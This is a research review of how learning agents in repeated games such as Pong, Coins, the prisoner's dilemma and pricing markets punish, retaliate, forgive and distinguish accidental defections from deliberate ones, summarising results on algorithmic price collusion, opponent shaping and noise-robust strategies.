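In ordinary Pong, the reward-based rule did slightly better than approximate Markov tit-for-tat and needed much less computation. In risky Pong, the reward-based rule no longer deterred defection, because defectors could often score for a long time before the losses appeared. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat still deterred them, but two copies playing each other now lost 3.6 points each. A likely reason is that the rare large losses made its simulated estimates noisier and caused more false alarms, although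 Peysakhovich and Lerer don't discuss this. They conclude that agents will need to combine evidence about results with evidence about intentions.

### Learning which moves do harm

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, published in May 2026, trains a network to predict harm. The network flags any move to which it assigns more than an equal share of the total probability. After training, it stays fixed while the agents learn to play and fine one another for flagged moves.

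The fine is largest for the move the network rates most harmful and proportionally smaller for other flagged moves. In Coins, the largest fine is 1.1 points, just above the 1 point a stolen coin is worth, and the punisher also loses 1.1 points by imposing it. The probability of punishing starts at 100% and falls by the share of past periods in which the partner's defections did not decrease. If they did not decrease in eight of ten periods, the agent punishes only 20% of the defections it detects.

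This adjustment limits the damage from recurring misfires. If the network wrongly flags a habit that the partner can't or won't give up, the fines become rarer. They also become rarer for a stubborn defector. Fines can't set off counter-fines, because the network evaluates only moves in the game and learns only from the game's own rewards.

The researchers compared the method with seven others in four games: Coins, clearing snow, hunting stags and foraging for berries. It earned the highest total reward or learned fastest in each. Replacing the trained network with an untrained one cut the total reward in Coins from 24.6 to 0.01, roughly what two agents earn if they grab every coin. The swap also cut the reward from 119.6 to 31.8 in the snow game, from 19.0 to 0.01 in the stag hunt, and from 439 to 61 in foraging. Fines therefore helped only when they targeted the right moves. Punishing every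 detected defection, instead of adjusting the probability of punishment, made almost no difference when agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting.

Several of the competing methods let agents learn when to punish. In one, which rewarded agents for punishing in line with a group norm, both Coins players came to punish every move and never learned to collect coins. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, found a milder form of this problem in groups of five agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and learned whether to fine one another. Agents that could fine their own partners at first widely punished cooperators, then learned to punish only defectors. When outsiders punished instead, cooperation developed sooner, but the groups never stopped punishing cooperators altogether. Dasgupta and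 Musolesi suggest that defection disappeared too quickly for the outsiders to learn whom to punish. The agents saw every move correctly, so these misfires came from learning alone.

The detection rule in Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation can lead an agent to punish harmless moves. It counts a move as a defection if its probability is above an even share. Probabilities add up to 1, so at least one move will be above that share unless all are exactly equal. Suppose the partner is far from any coin and none of its five moves can do harm. If small errors in the network give one move 21%, another 19% and the rest 20%, the first counts as a defection. It also gets the full fine, because the fine depends on how the move compares with the others, not on how much harm it does. A minimum level of predicted harm, below which the agent never punishes, would prevent this.

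Such misfires wouldn't show up directly in the main scores, because the scores leave out both the fines and the cost of imposing them. But the researchers also tracked how often an agent punished fixed opponents in the stag hunt and in a public goods game, where five players decide whether to pay into a shared pot. In both games, the agent rarely punished consistent cooperators.

Their proof that agents learn to cooperate in the public goods game assumes that the network never flags a contribution and always flags a refusal. An agent that contributes 1 unit gets back only 0.6, so fines from the four possible punishers have to total more than 0.4, or 0.1 each. If the network flags contributions with probability p and refusals with probability q, the condition becomes (q − p) × fine > 0.1. At the fine of 0.7 used in the experiments, q has to exceed p by only about 14 percentage points, so agents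 still have an incentive to contribute even with a fairly poor detector. But if p is 10%, each contributor loses an average of 0.28 units a round to undeserved fines and another 0.28 to imposing them on others, out of the 2 units it gains from full cooperation.

None of the reported experiments added errors to an agent's moves or observations. The closest test used opponents that always moved at random, rather than cooperators that occasionally made mistakes. It is therefore unknown how often this method would punish an accident, or whether its agents would keep cooperating afterwards.

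## What sets off the price wars of learning pricing agents?

Almost any unfamiliar price can start a price war between two learning sellers, even a price rise that does not harm the rival. Researchers disagree about whether these learned reactions are punishments.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard experiment. Two Q-learning agents sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price, at which neither could earn more in a single period by changing its own price, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93. Each agent remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it has to learn a response to 225 situations (15 × 15). The discount factor γ is 0.95. The agents often try random prices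 at first and do so less as training goes on.

Without communicating, the agents settled on prices that earned them on average 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. Cooperation between sellers harms their customers, so a misfire can benefit the public, though the benefit may be small. If an accident every 100 periods set off a price war lasting five, customers would pay less only about 5% of the time.

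### The response to a price cut

Calvano and colleagues trained pricing agents, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When a pair had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival cut to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut.

The agent that had made the forced cut also charged a low price in the next period, although its rival's last price had been high. Both agents respond to the same record of prices, so they charge low prices at the same time and return to high prices together, as two players of win-stay, lose-shift do. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in a simplified market learned win-stay, lose-shift.

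Calvano and colleagues interpreted the price war as a learned punishment. It made the forced price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the deviating agent's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. The agents never learned grim trigger, which the researchers attribute to the random experiments agents make during training. These experiments act like accidental deviations, so two grim-trigger agents would have been stuck in a price war until further experiments happened to move them both out of it.

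### The same response to a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises, as well as price cuts, set off aggressive price wars, even though a seller that raises its price sends customers to its rival and so gives the rival nothing to punish. They also found that agents sometimes settle on outcomes worse for them than ordinary competition and then punish departures from those outcomes.

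Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million periods each, froze them, and saw the same reaction in most pairs. On their collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, the trained pairs averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.78.

When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, its rival's price fell by 0.30 on average, to almost exactly the competitive price. When they forced one agent up to the monopoly price, its rival's price typically fell to about 1.51, so customers got nearly as large a discount from the rival after a harmless price rise as after a cut.

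A better rule could avoid only one of these two misfires, the war over a price rise. An agent can't tell a forced cut from a greedy one, so it has to respond to both to deter undercutting. But the agents see each other's prices exactly, so they could ignore every rise and still respond to every cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built such a rule by hand. It charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and the high price otherwise. The rule fits into the same table of 225 situations that the agents use. Deterrence therefore doesn't require a war over a price rise, and agents that start one have learned a flawed rule.

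Outdated experience helps explain the price wars. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, random exploration alone led an agent to try each price in each situation about 20 times on average. Most of those trials came early, while the rival was also choosing many of its prices at random.

### Why the war ends with one partner and not another

When both agents' policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so prices must eventually repeat, either staying constant or cycling. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, every starting point led to the same final pattern. A retaliation spiral can't last between such agents, because prices eventually return to that pattern after any disturbance.

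After a forced cut, prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 of the 1,024 pairs, taking 4.7 periods on average. They did not return in the other 18, so a single accidental cut may occasionally change prices permanently. The episode cost the agent that made the cut 0.17 in discounted profit, roughly half of the 0.32 or so that each seller earns per period when both charge 1.78.

The small number of situations does not fully explain this stability. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested pairs whose tables were filled with random numbers. Those pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials and took 14 periods on average, while trained pairs returned in 99% and took five. Even in trained pairs, the return didn't depend on what had caused the disturbance.

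The stability disappeared when the researchers paired agents from different training runs. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which means the average price dropped from about 1.78 to 1.53. In 7% of the 2,000 new pairings, the average price was below the competitive price.

The agents' responses to unfamiliar prices are a more likely cause of the collapse than disagreement about how much to charge. Disagreement does not explain why agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price did just as badly together, with an index of 0.138. Each agent faces prices that its old partner rarely charged, and responds with a price that is unfamiliar to its new partner. The result resembles a retaliation spiral, but it can start without an accident. A forced price cut made no visible difference in these pairings, because the agents had no steady high price to return to.

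This collapse need not last if the agents keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners and let them continue learning, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the maximum, then regained most of what it had lost. The agents settled down in less than a tenth of their original training time, but this still took tens of thousands of periods. If sellers changed prices every five minutes, 30,000 periods would last more than three months.

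### Is the price war a punishment?

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers protect by punishing anyone who undercuts them. If the price wars don't protect high prices in this way, customers still overpay, but a regulator would be wrong to assume that the sellers keep prices high by threatening to punish each other.

Calvano and colleagues offer evidence for punishment beyond the fact that the price cut was unprofitable. When they forced a small cut, both agents responded by charging even less than the forced price. They argue that a system drifting back to its resting point would have no reason to overshoot. Agents that could not punish, because they had no memory of past prices, earned only a little more than competitive profits. Making agents less patient also weakened collusion, and at γ = 0.35 the extra profit dropped to 16% of the maximum. Across learning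 settings, harsher responses correlated with higher profits (correlation of 0.76).

In about half of their sessions, each agent's usual pricing was the best response to its rival's strategy. In the other sessions the agents came close, and the average loss from not choosing the best response was 0.2%.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs of agents. They then froze each partner's strategy and calculated the most profitable plan against it, allowing the deviating agent to anticipate every reaction and deviate again. That plan raised the agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already earning the most they could against each other's strategy in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

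The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of cheating. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the earlier calculation measures whether a single change pays if the agent then goes back to its learned strategy. In their own calculation, the agent can change its whole strategy. In five pairs that they trained until behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the best plan still gained 10.4%, so differences in training explain only part of the gap.

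They also paired each frozen agent with a grim-trigger seller that began by charging a high price. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. This is weaker evidence against learned punishment, because the agents had never met such a partner and, with learning switched off, could not find out how it would respond.

High prices can also survive without any threat. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learners can lock in a high price if they happen never to try undercutting it during training, and so never discover that undercutting pays. Chance can lock in the competitive price in the same way. But the paper also gives conditions under which a learned table contains a grim-trigger strategy, so the theory allows for both explanations.

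The result for agents without memory is also less decisive than it looks. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studies such agents in a model where their owners choose how much the agents explore. In every equilibrium of the model, both owners earn more than the competitive payoff, although neither agent can respond directly to its rival's last price. Low profits among agents without memory may therefore reflect how those agents explored.

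Some of the evidence fits either reading. Price wars that follow a price rise don't rule out deterrence, because a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the usual price. Overshooting, where prices drop far below their usual level, doesn't establish deterrence, because it also happens after a rise, when there is no gain from cheating for a punishment to cancel.

The profitable deviation plans matter more, because a punishment deters cheating only if it makes cheating unprofitable. The price wars make a single price cut unprofitable, and an agent that tries one during training may learn to avoid it, but a well-planned series of cuts is still profitable. The high prices survive partly because neither agent finds such a plan.

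### When weak demand looks like cheating

Sellers in these experiments see each other's prices, but in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learners choose how much to produce and see only the resulting market price, as in Green and Porter's model of cartels. The price equals a demand level, which is 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the firms' total output. Each firm would produce 100 units under competition and 75 under perfect collusion.

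Suppose each firm has settled on 80 units. The price is then 150 when demand is high and 130 when it is low. But the price is also 130 if demand is high and one firm has secretly raised its output to 100, so a firm that sees 130 can't tell whether demand is low or another firm has cheated.

The agents learned to produce more after a low price, whatever its cause, so weak demand set off price wars just as cheating did. Calvano and colleagues found that the agents still earned 76% of the extra profit from perfect collusion when outputs were hidden. That was only slightly less than the 80% they earned with the same random demand and visible outputs.

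The wars also ended on their own. In Green and Porter's model, firms fight for a fixed number of periods, but an agent that remembers only the last price can't count periods. If it fought whenever the price was below a threshold, its own high output would keep the price low and the war would never end. Instead, the agents learned to respond in proportion to the fall in price.

Suppose, for example, that each firm raises its output by a quarter of the shortfall in price. After one period of weak demand, the price is 20 below its usual high-demand level, so each firm produces 5 more units. If demand then returns to high and stays high, the combined increase of 10 units leaves the price 10 below that level, and in the following period it is 5 below. The price war fades because each round of retaliation is half as strong as the last.

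The agents also punished more harshly when the evidence of an expansion was clearer. Calvano and colleagues held demand at one level and forced a firm to expand. The learned response was harsher when demand was weak than when it was strong, because weak demand alone could explain the price after an expansion in strong demand but not after one in weak demand. In the example, an expansion to 100 units when demand is low pushes the price down to 110, which never happens when both firms produce 80.

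Like the price wars in Green and Porter's model, these misfires are closer to unavoidable than a war over a visible price rise is. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited only agents that see each other's prices, so their results don't show how much these wars deter.

### When only one seller knows why the price fell

Weak demand affects both firms' view of the market in the same way. The problem is harder when one seller has a good reason to cut its price and the other can't see that reason. Calvano and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020 but did not test it.

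*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) studies two Q-learners that sell identical products, so the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Demand is randomly high or low in each period. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, because there are more sales to capture. Moderately patient sellers can reduce this temptation by charging less in those periods.

When both agents could see the current level of demand and γ was 0.76, about half of the pairs learned to charge more when demand was low (2.11 on average) than when it was high (1.05). Pairs didn't settle on this pattern when only one agent could see demand. The table gives each seller's average profit per period under the most common pricing pattern in each case.

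| Who sees the current demand | Profit at γ = 0.96 | Profit at γ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| One seller | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither seller | 7.02 | 3.63 |

At γ = 0.76, profits were 43% lower when only one seller saw demand than when both did. According to Ye, this happens because the informed agent lowers its price when demand is high and the uninformed agent mistakes the cut for cheating. The resulting price wars teach the informed agent to charge the same low price all the time. More patient sellers avoid most of the damage because they usually charge one price at every level of demand, so the uninformed agent sees few price cuts to misread.

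This explanation is plausible, but Ye inferred it from the agents' final prices and profits and did not track the price wars during training. An uninformed agent also faces a rival whose price changes for no reason it can see, and that alone could make learning harder. Even when both agents were informed, undercutting was profitable about 55% of the time, so punishment was not clearly keeping prices high.

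Sellers earned the most when neither was informed, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the losses. At γ = 0.76, if only one seller acquired a perfect demand forecast, its profit would fall from 3.63 to 1.92, and its rival's would fall by the same amount.

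## Do agents trained with mistakes learn to forgive them?

Some do, but only if forgiving their training partners earns more reward than retaliating. Mistakes in training let an agent try both retaliating and cooperating after a defection, so it can learn that a cooperative partner will resume cooperating. Without that experience, its response to a first accidental defection depends on estimates that training never corrected.

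It can also learn the opposite. The Q-learner that faced grim trigger learned to defect constantly when its opponent made occasional errors.

### Exploration supplies mistakes, then stops

Most learning agents already make mistakes in training because they explore. A Q-learner typically picks a random move with a small probability and otherwise picks the move with the highest estimated value. To its partner, a random defection looks just like an execution error. After each move, the agent updates one entry in its table:

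Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[u + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the previous round's pair of moves, a is the agent's move, u is its payoff, s′ is the resulting situation and α is the learning rate. Because the formula takes the maximum over the next moves a′, the agent values each move as if it would make no random moves of its own afterwards. Its partner's random moves do affect the estimates, so the agent still allows for its partner's future mistakes.

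Developers usually reduce exploration during training so that behaviour can settle. Suppose two agents explore in every round at first, and the rate halves every 10,000 rounds. After 100,000 rounds the rate is about 0.1%, and each agent will explore only about 14 more times, however long training lasts. About half of those random moves will be defections, so if the agents started cooperating only at that point, each would see its partner defect by accident about seven times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the old estimate would still have 48% of the weight after seven updates.

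Constant exploration avoids this problem. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) uses fixed exploration rates between 1% and 10%. At 1%, each agent would defect by accident about 500 times in 100,000 rounds of cooperation.

But too much exploration undermines the cooperation it is meant to protect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners with suitable starting estimates can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift, which repairs mistakes within two rounds. The condition for continuing to play win-stay, lose-shift is almost the same with 1% exploration as with no exploration, but higher rates make it harder to meet.

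### Forgiveness can disappear before it pays

Agents can fail to learn forgiveness for reasons other than lack of practice. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated learners that had exact information about how each small change in strategy would affect their payoffs. In some populations, forgiveness still disappeared permanently.

Each of Wolfe and Plotkin's 2,500 agents had a reactive strategy: it cooperated with probability p after its partner cooperated, and with probability q after its partner defected. They call p reciprocity and q forgiveness. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by c = 0.5 and raised its partner's by b = 1, so two cooperators earned 0.5 each and two defectors earned nothing. At every step, each agent played everybody and then changed p and q in the direction that raised its average payoff fastest.

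To see which direction that is, let r be the partner's p − q, which is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Let r₀ be the same difference for the learner, and let x be the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates. Wolfe and Plotkin's gradients can then be written as

gain from raising p = (br − c) × x / (1 − r r₀)

gain from raising q = (br − c) × (1 − x) / (1 − r r₀).

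An extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by c but raises the partner's probability of cooperating in return by r, which is worth br. Cooperating more therefore increases the agent's payoff only against partners whose r is above c/b, which is 1/2 here. The factors x and 1 − x reflect how often the agent uses each probability, so an agent whose partner rarely cooperates gains or loses little by changing p.

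The agents began with random strategies, so r averaged zero and every agent gained by lowering both reciprocity (p) and forgiveness (q). As defection spread, x fell towards zero, and p almost stopped changing while q kept falling. In a population of constant defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Forgiveness soon reached its minimum throughout the population.

Wolfe and Plotkin compared a population in which every agent had a learning rate of 0.2 with one whose rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39. In the mixed population, some slow learners started with high reciprocity, and their strategies barely changed during the early decline. By the time their strategies did change, most of their partners were defecting, so they lost their forgiveness but kept their reciprocity. They ended up close to tit-for-tat, which gave others a reason to cooperate. The uniform population had higher average reciprocity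 at this stage, but none of its agents had kept as much as the most reciprocal slow learners, and it ended in constant defection.

Once most agents are close to tit-for-tat, an agent gains a lot by forgiving. With a 0.1% error rate, two tit-for-tat players get an average payoff of 0.25 a round, half of what they would get from steady cooperation. If one of them starts forgiving an extra 1% of defections, its average rises to about 0.43. Forgiveness therefore rose in the mixed population until agents forgave about half of all defections, which is the most that generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive with these payoffs.

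Wolfe and Plotkin also switched the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The population that started with mixed rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they gave all its agents the same low rate. The population that started with a uniform rate still ended in defection, even with varied rates. The range of learning rates mattered only because it preserved reciprocity early on.

Whether a population was mixed or uniform mattered again when something disturbed the cooperation. When a uniform population was playing generous tit-for-tat, raising every agent's forgiveness by one millionth sent it back to defection. Wolfe and Plotkin then shifted the strategies of random groups of agents by larger amounts, in 500 simulations of each kind of population. All of the mixed populations returned to full reciprocity, but none of the uniform ones did.

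Mistaken moves don't explain the difference between the two populations, because all the agents kept their probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which is equivalent to a 0.1% error rate. Wolfe and Plotkin never varied this rate, so the study leaves open whether more frequent mistakes would have saved the uniform population.

Random changes to the strategies themselves did sustain cooperation in populations. When Wolfe and Plotkin added random noise to each update, uniform populations also came to play something close to generous tit-for-tat. Isolated pairs did not benefit, and 98.9% of the 1,000 pairs that learned with noisy updates fell below 5% cooperation. The noise was weaker in the pairs than in the populations, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result is a reason for developers to be cautious about training two agents only against each other.

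### Training for a noisy tournament

The clearest test of training with mistaken moves comes from an older paper, *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies to score well against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod library. They mostly used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring strategies in each generation and create variants of them. They then ran tournaments among 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated them 50,000 times.

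In the tournament without noise, the top 11 strategies had all been trained. In the next, 5% of moves were flipped. The table shows how training with the same noise affected two types of strategy: a small neural network, and a machine with 16 internal states and fixed rules for moving between them.

| Strategy | Noise in training | Points per round, no noise | Points per round, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
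| Neural network | None | 2.91 | 2.41 |
| Neural network | 5% | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 16-state machine | None | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| 16-state machine | 5% | 2.92 | 2.52 |

Training with noise raised scores by 0.12 to 0.14 points a round in the noisy tournament and lowered them by 0.03 to 0.05 in the noiseless one. In the noisy tournament, it moved the neural network from fourth place to second and the 16-state machine from tenth to third.

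Not every design trained with noise reached the top of the rankings. One strategy, which looked up its probability of cooperating from both players' last two moves and the opponent's first two, came eleventh after such training, while the version trained without noise missed the top 15. Harper and colleagues suggest that the last two rounds are too few to distinguish accidents from probes, apologies and retaliation.

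DBS, a hand-written strategy that models its opponent's rules and ignores occasional departures from them, came first. Harper and colleagues found that DBS did not win at 1% noise with its default settings. Hutter later tested strategies against a larger pool of 239 opponents, and DBS did best among the earlier strategies at 1%, 5% and 10% noise.

A high tournament score doesn't mean that two copies of a strategy can recover from a mistake. One strategy that Harper and colleagues trained without noise came tenth in the noiseless tournament. It looks only at the previous round, so its behaviour is easy to work out:

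| Previous round | Chance that it cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| Only the opponent defected | 52% |
| Only it defected | 0% |
| Both defected | 12% |

If one of two copies defects by accident, it keeps defecting until the other retaliates. After that, they return to mutual cooperation only if both cooperate right after a round of mutual defection, which happens about 1.5% of the time. Recovery takes about 100 rounds on average, even though each copy forgives more than half of the defections it meets while cooperating. Recovery is slow because the player that made the mistake has learned to exploit a forgiving partner instead of returning to cooperation.

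The trained strategies at the top of the noiseless tournament never defected first but quickly retaliated against weaker opponents. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) compared 195 strategies across 45,686 tournaments with varying opponents and found that the most important feature for success was how a strategy's cooperation rate compared with the average and median rates in its tournament. In standard tournaments, the best approach was to cooperate about as often as the typical player.

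In noisy tournaments with error rates below 50%, no trained strategy made Glynatsi and Knight's top 15, while grim trigger came fourth and constant defection fifteenth. This is consistent with the results at 5% noise, because Glynatsi and Knight drew the error rates at random and about half of these tournaments had rates above 25%. At 25%, at least one of the two moves goes wrong in 44% of rounds, so there is little cooperation to preserve.

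### Tit-for-tat, rediscovered without noise

Another line of research trains agents to influence how their partners learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind called LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its payoff on the assumption that its partner's strategy will stay the same. A LOLA agent instead maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

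where V₁ is its expected payoff, θ₁ and θ₂ are the two strategies, and Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can take into account that defecting now will teach its partner to defect.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents with exact payoff calculations played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. Mutual cooperation earned −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of ordinary learners −1.98. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) closely reproduced both scores.

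*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats each whole game as one move in a longer game and learns which strategy to play next. Two M-FOS agents largely settled on tit-for-tat, with an average score of −1.01. Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 while its partner averaged −2.14, less than the partner would have scored under mutual defection. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these discoveries surprised the researchers.

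Agents that learn tit-for-tat also acquire its weakness, which is that a single mistake can set off repeated retaliation. With 1% execution noise, two exact tit-for-tat players would average about −1.17 per round at the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, and −1.5 in a very long game. Learned policies only approximate tit-for-tat, so they might do better or worse.

No published experiment appears to have frozen LOLA or M-FOS agents and then injected mistakes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests robustness by changing how often the opponent cooperates at the start of training, which doesn't show how trained agents respond to mistakes. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) comes closer by counting how POLA, a later variant of LOLA introduced in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), responds to defections in Coins. In 72 cases where its partner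 defected while it cooperated, POLA kept cooperating about 69% of the time. Those defections came from the partner's learned policy, though, and an accidental defection may lead to a different sequence of moves.

Some evidence suggests that shaping can fail badly when two copies of an agent play each other. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −100. LOLA agents learned to drive straight at their partners to make them swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −86.

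### Which mistakes to train with

The best-supported choice is to train with execution errors at roughly the rate expected in use. At a 5% error rate, a two-player game of 200 rounds contains about 20 errors, which gives an agent plenty of practice in responding to them. At 0.1%, two thirds of such games contain none. A developer who expects errors to be rare in use could make them more common in training, or start some games just after a defection.

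High error rates, however, can make cooperation collapse. Mahadew and Shock varied execution noise from 0 to 25% for agents that learned a partner's reactions during play. When two agents that tried to infer each other's intentions played together, mutual cooperation dropped to 25% of rounds between 10% and 15% noise. This collapse did not occur when the agents played against a fixed tit-for-tat player. Against win-stay, lose-shift, cooperation broke down at every noise level above zero because the agents learned to exploit their partner.

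Training with one type of error may not prepare agents for another. Agents that practise only with execution errors could learn to settle disputes the way contrite tit-for-tat does, which fails after a misperception. In a study by Calvano and colleagues, output-setting firms trained with a noisy signal and learned price wars that faded on their own, but both firms saw the same signal. Agents that will each see a different signal in use need to train that way too.

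The choice of training partners matters at least as much as the error rate. An agent needs partners that return to cooperation, or it will learn that forgiving is pointless. It also needs partners that punish exploitation, or it will learn to take advantage of forgiveness. Copies of itself may do neither. Wolfe and Plotkin's results favour large groups whose members learn at different speeds, since outcomes were often mixed in groups of ten. However, their agents had only two probabilities to adjust, and it is unclear whether the same variety would help deep reinforcement learning agents.

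## Can an agent tell an accident from an attack?

An agent can sometimes tell an accident from an attack. If it knows the error rate, it can work out how likely it is that a defection was an accident, which helps it keep cooperating with a partner whose strategy is fixed. But when both agents reason this way, one wrong guess can create real hostility between them, and each then correctly detects that the other is hostile.

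### How much one defection proves

Suppose a share h of partners are hostile and always intend to defect, while the rest always intend to cooperate. Noise flips each intended move with probability ε. By Bayes' rule, if a new partner defects in the first round, the probability that it did so by accident is

P(accident) = (1 − h)ε / [(1 − h)ε + h(1 − ε)].

If 5% of moves are errors and 2% of partners are hostile, then out of 10,000 partners, 9,800 mean to cooperate and 490 of them defect by accident, while 190 of the 200 hostile partners defect on purpose. A partner's first defection is therefore an accident with probability 490/680, or 72%. If the partner defects again in the next round, the probability that it means to cooperate drops to 12%. If it cooperates instead, the probability returns to 98%, its value before the first defection.

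An accident is the more likely explanation whenever h is below ε, so the rarer errors are, the more likely it is that a defection was an attack. If the error rate is 1% and 2% of partners are still hostile, the probability that a defection was an accident is only 33%.

The 12% figure assumes that the agent kept cooperating after the first defection. If it retaliated, a well-meaning tit-for-tat partner would defect in reply, so the second defection would be weak evidence of an attack. An agent that waits one more round against a constant defector scores only 1 point less (0 instead of 1), so waiting is often reasonable even when an attack is the more likely explanation.

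Real partners can also change. An agent that assumed they never do would need to see about 100 defections to outweigh 100 rounds of cooperation. A practical method has to detect a change sooner without reacting to every accidental defection.

### Waiting to see whether it happens again

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a method for telling accidents from attacks. Their program, DBS, is the hand-written strategy that later won Harper and colleagues' tournament with 5% noise.

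DBS describes its partner with four rules, one for each possible pair of moves in the previous round, and initially assumes that the partner plays tit-for-tat. When the partner responds to the same situation in the same way several times in a row, DBS adopts that response as a firm rule, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation". If the partner later breaks the rule, DBS starts counting violations but chooses its own moves as if the rule still held. A single move that follows the rule resets the count.

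Once the count passes a limit, DBS treats the partner as changed and revises its model. The limit was 4 in the most successful version, so a revision required five violations without a conforming move in between. With 10% noise, a partner that means to follow the rule has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking it by accident on five given occasions.

Errors sometimes cluster, so Au and Nau did not rely only on a running average of the partner's behaviour. In a 200-round game with 10% noise, they calculate an 84% chance of errors in two consecutive rounds and a 16% chance of errors in three in a row. After such a cluster, an average that gives more weight to recent moves can shift enough to make an agent give up on a cooperative partner.

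Nine versions of DBS played in a 2005 competition with 165 programs, 200-round games and 10% noise. Seven finished in the top ten. The best came third with 408 points a game, behind two programs that each had 19 teammates that gave up points to raise its score. Tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388 points.

Against programs outside such teams, the best version of DBS achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, about as often as tit-for-two-tats (55%) and more often than tit-for-tat (33%). Partners took advantage of it, defecting while it cooperated, in 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for each of the other two.

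Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could still exploit DBS by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting on purpose. Isolated defections never reach the limit because the count keeps resetting to zero.

Hutter closes most of this gap by counting defections over the whole game. Let N be the number of times the agent has cooperated, and n the number of times its partner defected in the following round. After at least five cooperative moves, the agent always cooperates as long as

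(n − εN) / √(ε(1 − ε)N) < 2,

and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. (The denominator is never allowed to fall below 1.) After 400 cooperative moves at 5% noise, the agent expects 20 accidents and forgives up to 28 defections. After 10,000 it expects 500 and forgives up to 543. A hypocrite can therefore get away with about 8 extra defections in the first 400 rounds, but only 43 in 10,000. The count also leaves out defections that follow the agent's own defections, so a partner that merely retaliates for the agent's slips doesn't look hostile.

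DBS also fails to cooperate with a copy of itself, a weakness that doesn't show up in tournaments. According to Hutter, each copy at first models the other as forgiving and exploitable, so both start defecting. Each then models the other as a constant defector, and the best response is to keep defecting. Hutter's own adaptive strategy had the same problem until he added a rule that returns it to forgiving play when adapting has earned it significantly less.

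### When both agents try to read intentions

Mahadew and Shock studied the same problem with agents that hold explicit beliefs about what their partner meant to do. Each agent knows the error rate but has to learn how its partner responds. It keeps a table of how often the partner intended to cooperate after each pair of intended moves, and goes through these steps:

1. It uses the table to predict what the partner will intend.
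2. It sees the moves actually played and updates its prediction by Bayes' rule.
3. It compares plans several rounds long and chooses its next move by expected payoff and by how much it would learn about the partner.
4. At regular intervals, it adds the intentions it has inferred to the table.

The agent had to value learning to cooperate often. Early in a game against tit-for-tat, cooperating teaches the agent more than defecting does, so it tries cooperating and finds that its partner reciprocates. At 10% noise, this led to mutual cooperation in about 70% of rounds. Without the value placed on learning, mutual cooperation never exceeded 20% of rounds at any substantial noise level.

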